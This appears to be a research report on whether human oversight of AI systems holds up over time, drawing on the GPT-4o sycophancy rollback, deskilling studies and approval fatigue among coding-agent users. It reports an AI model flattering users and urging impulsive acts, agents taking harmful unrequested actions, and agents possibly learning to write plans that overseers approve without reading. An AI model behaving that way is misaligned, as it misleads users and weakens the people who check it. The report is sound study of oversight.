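A much larger feedback loop failed publicly in 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that its responses were too focused on pleasing users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

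OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a new signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the signal could reward agreement as well as quality. OpenAI initially assessed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

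Before the release, OpenAI had evidence from three sources:

| Source | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Standard tests on stored questions | Generally good results, but no test for sycophancy |
| A trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the new version |
| Staff who spent time talking to the model | Some thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off |

The testers didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI released the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

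OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as it should, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

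The trial users couldn't easily have caught this. Their ratings helped to decide whether to release the model, and the same kind of rating had helped to train it. A model trained to get a thumbs-up will tend to do well in a trial that counts thumbs-ups. The benefits office would make the same mistake if it trained a network on what caseworkers sign and then judged it by how often they sign its results. The staff testers' unease was vaguer than the ratings, but it wasn't the kind of feedback used to train the model.

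This is OpenAI's own account, and the company describes the causes as likely rather than certain. The GPT-4o case also differs from the benefits office because a thumbs-up expresses an opinion about one answer, while a caseworker's decision is supposed to be correct. Still, the account is a rare detailed record of a system with real users that changed in response to their feedback and got worse.

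OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics look good, and to give more weight to staff testers. It also reported that stored memories had worsened sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. This matters for any office that relies on notes, because a note about what a user likes can push answers in the same direction as a thumbs-up.

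Training a model to resist pressure can also make it worse at accepting valid corrections. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes "unsupported yielding", where a model gives up a correct answer because the user pushes back without offering anything new, from "rational updating", where it drops a wrong answer after the user supplies relevant evidence. A model that never changed its answer would avoid unsupported yielding but would be impossible to correct. The office needs a system that holds its answer when a caseworker just types "are you sure?" and changes it when the caseworker points to the dates on the statement. The office has to test for both behaviors, since a model can improve on one while getting worse on the other.

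### An experiment that lasts for months

Each of these studies covers part of the question, and most were short. Workers in Bansal and colleagues' study saw one update in 150 rounds of a game, and participants in Solomon and colleagues' study typically finished in about 25 minutes. The pathology laboratories' records cover years of real use but don't measure accuracy.

To find out whether understanding and corrections last, researchers would have to follow real caseworkers for perhaps six months while the network changed monthly. They could randomly assign teams to three versions of the system. The first would stay the same, the second would retrain on the team's decisions, and the third would retrain only on independently checked claims. Half the caseworkers in each retrained group would see the claims on which the new network differed most from the old one, and the other half would get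 a short notice.

Each month the researchers would measure:

- how many of the network's errors the caseworkers caught, and how many correct results they overrode
- how well the caseworkers could predict the network's answer on new claims before seeing it
- how many earlier corrections still worked on similar claims
- how many decisions were wrong in the end

If the caseworkers' predictions got worse after each update but recovered within a week, the office could add extra checks during that week. If the predictions got worse from month to month, the network would be changing faster than people could learn, and the office should retrain it less often. If corrections disappeared in the second group but lasted in the third, the problem would be the use of unchecked approvals as labels. If they disappeared in both groups, there would be a much stronger case for storing corrections outside the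 network.

The experiment would be labor-intensive because each estimate requires finding about 90 errors. If the network is wrong 5% of the time, researchers would have to independently check 1,800 claims per group each month, or 32,400 over six months for all three groups. They could check fewer claims by planting errors or accepting rougher monthly estimates.

As a much cheaper first step, an office could keep the old network running in the background for a month after each update, without showing anyone its results, and list the claims on which the two versions give different results. A caseworker who read 50 of those claims, without knowing which network produced which result, would learn more about the update than from checking 50 claims at random, because the update changed the result for every one of them.

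## Do overseers stay able and willing to intervene in daily work?

The typical experiment on people and AI lasts one session, but caseworkers do their job for years. Practice could make them better at catching the network's mistakes. It could also bore them, wear down their skills or teach them that disagreeing isn't worth the trouble.

### What automation leaves people to do

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on the operators of automated industrial processes, makes the classic argument for pessimism. Designers automate the tasks they know how to and leave the operator to monitor the machinery and take over when it fails. Taking over requires the manual skill to steady the process and enough understanding to find the fault. Operators develop both through practice, which automation takes away.

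Experienced operators move a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators overshoot and the output swings above and below the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who only watches for a year may start to overshoot like a beginner. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) adds that people need time to switch from watching to acting, and a failing process may not allow much time.

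The argument also applies to caseworkers, although they have no controls to handle. If the network pays all the simple claims and only the complicated ones reach a person, the caseworker rarely sees a delivery rider's ordinary paperwork. Familiarity with that paperwork is part of what helps a caseworker notice that a two-week statement is odd.

Bainbridge also pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated process have usually run it by hand, while their successors haven't. An office could therefore supervise its network well for years, then get worse at it as its older staff retire, even if the software stayed the same.

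### Call screeners who overruled a faulty score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide whether a report of possible child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them software that displays a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records about the family. If the predicted risk of a child being removed from home reached 18, the software labelled the investigation mandatory, and the screener needed a supervisor's approval to skip it.

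Some of the scores were wrong because a technical fault made the software read certain records as zero. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what the screeners had seen. Their data covered 11,802 calls between January 2015 and December 2017. The screeners were making real decisions at work, and the underlying model didn't change.

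The screeners paid attention to the tool. Calls that belonged in the mandatory group led to an investigation 58% of the time before the tool was introduced and 71% afterwards. But the screeners also noticed many of its errors. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the others. When the screen labelled an investigation mandatory, they investigated 66% of the time overall, but 57% of the time when the label was a mistake.

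The outcomes suggest they had good reasons. Of the calls they investigated in that 11-to-15 band, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the rest.

Still, more than half of the mistaken "mandatory" labels led to an investigation. Below the top band, the screeners also showed no clear reaction to scores that were too high. They may have been more worried about missing a child in danger than about investigating a family needlessly.

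### Clerks who almost never disagreed

From 2014, Polish job centres used a computerised interview to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help each person could get. Clerks could change the profile, though the system didn't learn from their decisions. Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz (2015), in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland*, a report for the digital-rights group Panoptykon Foundation, found that clerks did so in fewer than one case in a hundred.

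Nobody recalculated the Polish profiles, so it isn't clear how many of them the clerks should have changed. But it would be surprising if more than 99% were right. The two workplaces also differed in ways that probably mattered.

The biggest difference was that the screeners could check the software's output against other information. They had heard the call and could open the county's records, where the entries that the software misread as zero were still correct. The Polish clerks worked mainly from the same interview answers as the computer, so they had little to check its output against.

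De-Arteaga and colleagues also attribute the screeners' success to having time to look at those records. Accounts of the Polish system describe clerks who were short of time, worried about how their managers would react, and believed the computer was objective.

Both groups had the formal authority to disagree, but disagreeing seems to have been easier for the screeners. They could investigate a low-scoring call without asking anyone. They needed approval to skip an investigation that the screen marked as mandatory, yet they skipped about a third of those, so supervisors must have approved fairly often.

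The benefits office could give its caseworkers the same information, time and freedom to disagree that the screeners had. It would have more trouble reproducing the screeners' experience, because they had learned to judge calls before the software existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. Their data end less than a year and a half after the software arrived, which is too soon to show whether Bainbridge was right to worry about successors.

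### Doctors on days without the AI

The best-known evidence that skills fade comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

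The share of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

On days with the AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. This was higher than the 22.4% they found on days without it, but no better than their rate before the AI arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some earlier trials may have overstated the benefits of AI because they compared it with doctors whose unassisted work had already got worse.

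The study can't show that the AI caused the drop. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent looking.

The patients also differed between the two periods. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but the gastroenterologist Margaret Zhou, reviewing the study in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), thinks other differences probably remain. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed, so the doctors may mostly have missed less serious growths.

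Two other studies found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied a Japanese hospital that had AI in half of its examination rooms.

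| | Poland | Norway | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations analysed | 1,443 | 5,013 | 4,712 |
| When doctors worked without AI | On days when it was switched off, while still using it on others | After its removal | In rooms without it, while still using it in others |
| Detection without AI | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | No significant change | No decline over three years |

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect is temporary, which would explain why it appeared in Poland, where doctors still used the AI on other days, but not in Norway, where they had stopped. That is possible, but the Japanese doctors also still used AI, and their detection did not decline.

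The Norwegian result also offers limited reassurance. The six experienced doctors found growths of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the AI was introduced and 27.2% after its removal, but the margin of error allows for a fall to about 23%. The AI hadn't improved their detection, so perhaps they had never relied on it.

The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) points out that the Japanese study covered one hospital and that its team included people who had developed the AI. A letter about the same data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often without the AI as with it. The letter suggests that the AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. If so, an AI could misdirect overseers' attention even when they keep all their skills.

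*Augmentation or erosion?* searched the medical literature and found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Even there, three months seems a short time for such experienced doctors to lose their ability to recognize adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the AI become less motivated and less focused without it. That would be a loss of attention more than of ability, and should be easier to reverse.

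### Approving a coding agent's requests

People who supervise coding agents may make dozens of decisions in an afternoon, so habits can form quickly. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so this high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If 1% of requests were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99%.

The company's test with 1,053 paid testers is more worrying. Most of them approved a planted dangerous command. They blocked about 17% of the planted commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. Some of this drop may occur because people who click without reading get through more requests, and so are more likely to reach that point. Still, it fits the idea of approval fatigue, in which people who constantly have to approve requests stop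 reading them.

Users are much more likely to object when Claude presents a plan, and they reject 39% of plans. A plan describes what the agent is about to do with the user's project, and users usually have an opinion about that, but less often about a single command. Some rejections are probably changes of mind rather than caught mistakes, but they at least suggest that people read the plans.

Many users also turn off permission requests. By June 2026, 62% had either used a mode that skips permission checks or set the software to run shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer, without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

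People seem to supervise agents differently as they gain experience. An earlier Anthropic report, from February 2026, found that new users let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Blockchain News reports that the figure was over 40% by about 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

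In Baum and Laux's terms, these users have moved from a gate to a switch. Watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong could be a sensible way to supervise. However, someone who no longer approves each step has more reason to interrupt, so the rise in interruptions doesn't show that experienced users are more alert. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reposted in The Greek Courier, also cautions that users may be adjusting the product to their preferences, because manual approval was the default. The report counts interruptions but doesn't measure how many of the agent's mistakes users caught.

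Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode, where a second model checks the actions. An AI model graded the harm. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

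### Does overseeing wear people down?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that the decline feeds itself:

1. The user of an agent has their own work to do and has to supervise the agent at the same time.
2. The agent produces plans, explanations and actions faster than anyone can read them, so the user approves them on quick impressions, such as whether a plan sounds fluent.
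3. A user who mostly approves loses track of what the agent is doing and gets less practice at the underlying work.
4. The next mistake is then harder to spot, and the user depends on the agent even more.

If developers also train the agent on these approvals, it may learn to produce plans that are easy to wave through.

This position paper doesn't test its claim, but draws on research into automation, developers' accounts of their own work and an early study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The field evidence is mixed. Allegheny County's screeners were still catching errors after using the tool for months, and two of the three colonoscopy studies found no decline. But those screeners judged one call at a time from records they knew well, and few users of coding agents work in such good conditions.

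Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that agents take actions instead of returning results for the user to judge, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. The second argument is stronger, because people can learn an agent's weaknesses only if those weaknesses stay the same for a while.

Another objection is that oversight will become unnecessary as AI systems become better aligned with what people want. One reply is that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now, and that feedback from worn-out overseers is a poor way to align AI systems. This reply doesn't address cases where software already checks better than people do, as Anthropic's did on the planted commands. In those cases, it is more useful to ask what people should check instead.

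### How the proposed remedies hold up

Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies, some for developers and others for the organisations that use agents. The evidence for most of them is thin or indirect.

| Remedy | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | People record their own view before seeing the AI's | Made no overall difference in the heart-sound study |
| Better choice of decisions | People review a batch of actions together | Claude Code users reject far more plans than single requests |
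| Monitoring the overseer | Managers plant known errors and track review times | Can reveal a decline, but doesn't prevent it |
| Training and practice | Staff regularly do the work without AI | Mixed results in colonoscopy |
| Workload and scheduling | Staff take breaks and rotate between tasks | Testers caught less in long sessions, but nobody tested breaks |
| Role design | Managers reward careful review, not speed | Fits the contrast between Allegheny County and Poland |

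Regular practice without AI may not be enough to prevent the skill loss Bainbridge described. The Polish clinics switched the AI off on some days, and doctors' detection on those days still fell. In Japan, detection stayed steady with a similar mixture of assisted and unassisted work. Practice may help only if people treat it as practice and find out how they did. A caseworker who works without the network every Friday but never learns which decisions were wrong gets little from it.

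Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge performance. People may dislike friction, so a developer whose customers can switch to another agent has little reason to add it.

The most detailed test of interface changes is a three-month study by Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*. Kevin Baum, who co-wrote several of the papers behind the first view, also co-wrote this one. The researchers followed eight tutors on a university statistics course where 159 students used an AI learning assistant. Each tutor had to read at least five of the students' conversations a week and write feedback on the assistant's behaviour.

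The tutors found the workload manageable but the job repetitive, and they couldn't tell whether their feedback had any effect. One called it "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". After two months, the researchers made six changes, which the tutors used for about three weeks:

- **A filter** let tutors choose which conversations to review. They valued it because they could concentrate on the interesting ones.
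- **A shared page** let them show conversations to one another, which gave them a sense of community.
- **Comments on their feedback** helped them judge how well they were doing, but came too rarely.
- **A revision of the assistant**, based on their earlier feedback, told it to give shorter explanations and less revealing hints. Tutors liked seeing a result but wanted this to happen continuously.
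- **A save button** got little use for its intended purpose, although one tutor used it to collect cases to discuss with colleagues.
- **Messages to students** did little to connect tutors with students, who couldn't reply.

This is one of the few studies in which real overseers worked with a system that changed in response to their actions, though it changed only once. The study had no comparison group and measured how the tutors experienced the work, not how many of the assistant's errors they caught. A more pleasant job may keep people attentive, but the study can't show that it did.

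Faas and colleagues did find a problem that no interface can fix. The tutors disagreed about how the assistant should behave, and one noticed having made opposite judgements about similar conversations. The researchers conclude that someone responsible for the system has to set the standard. Likewise, if two caseworkers in the benefits office disagree about whether a spelling difference counts as a conflict between documents, a manager has to decide.

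The tutors' other complaint is easier to address. If the office told the caseworker that correcting the rider's claim had led to a fix for 40 similar claims, the caseworker would know the effort was worthwhile. The office should say this only if the fix worked.

### What years of data could settle

Overseers may perform poorly because they have lost a skill, because they still have it but have stopped paying attention, or because they never acquired it. Each problem needs a different remedy, but existing studies can't distinguish between them. Doing so would take years of records.

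Suppose a government introduces a system like the benefits network in 40 offices over two years, in random order. Offices still waiting for the system would serve as a comparison group, which the Polish colonoscopy study lacked. Every three months, caseworkers in all the offices would decide some claims without the system, and independent reviewers would establish the right answers. Offices already using the system would also plant a few errors in its results to see whether caseworkers caught them.

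If caseworkers' unassisted accuracy fell and was still low after several weeks without the network, they would have lost skill. If it recovered within days, the problem would be attention, and shorter sessions or more varied work would make more sense than retraining. If experienced staff kept their accuracy but people hired after the network arrived never reached the same level, Bainbridge would be right to worry about successors, and new staff should learn the job by hand first.

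The offices could test remedies in the same way, randomly assigning some teams to unassisted Fridays with feedback, some to regular rotation and some to neither. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% takes roughly 700 checked claims in each period, or more if accuracy falls for some caseworkers but not others. Forty offices could check that many between them, but it is far too many for one office.

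Companies that make coding agents could get answers sooner, because they already log every approval and interruption. With users' consent, they could occasionally show a fake dangerous request during real work, as Anthropic did with its paid testers, and follow the same people for a year. This would show whether users catch more dangerous requests after 750 sessions than they did at the start, or only approve requests faster.
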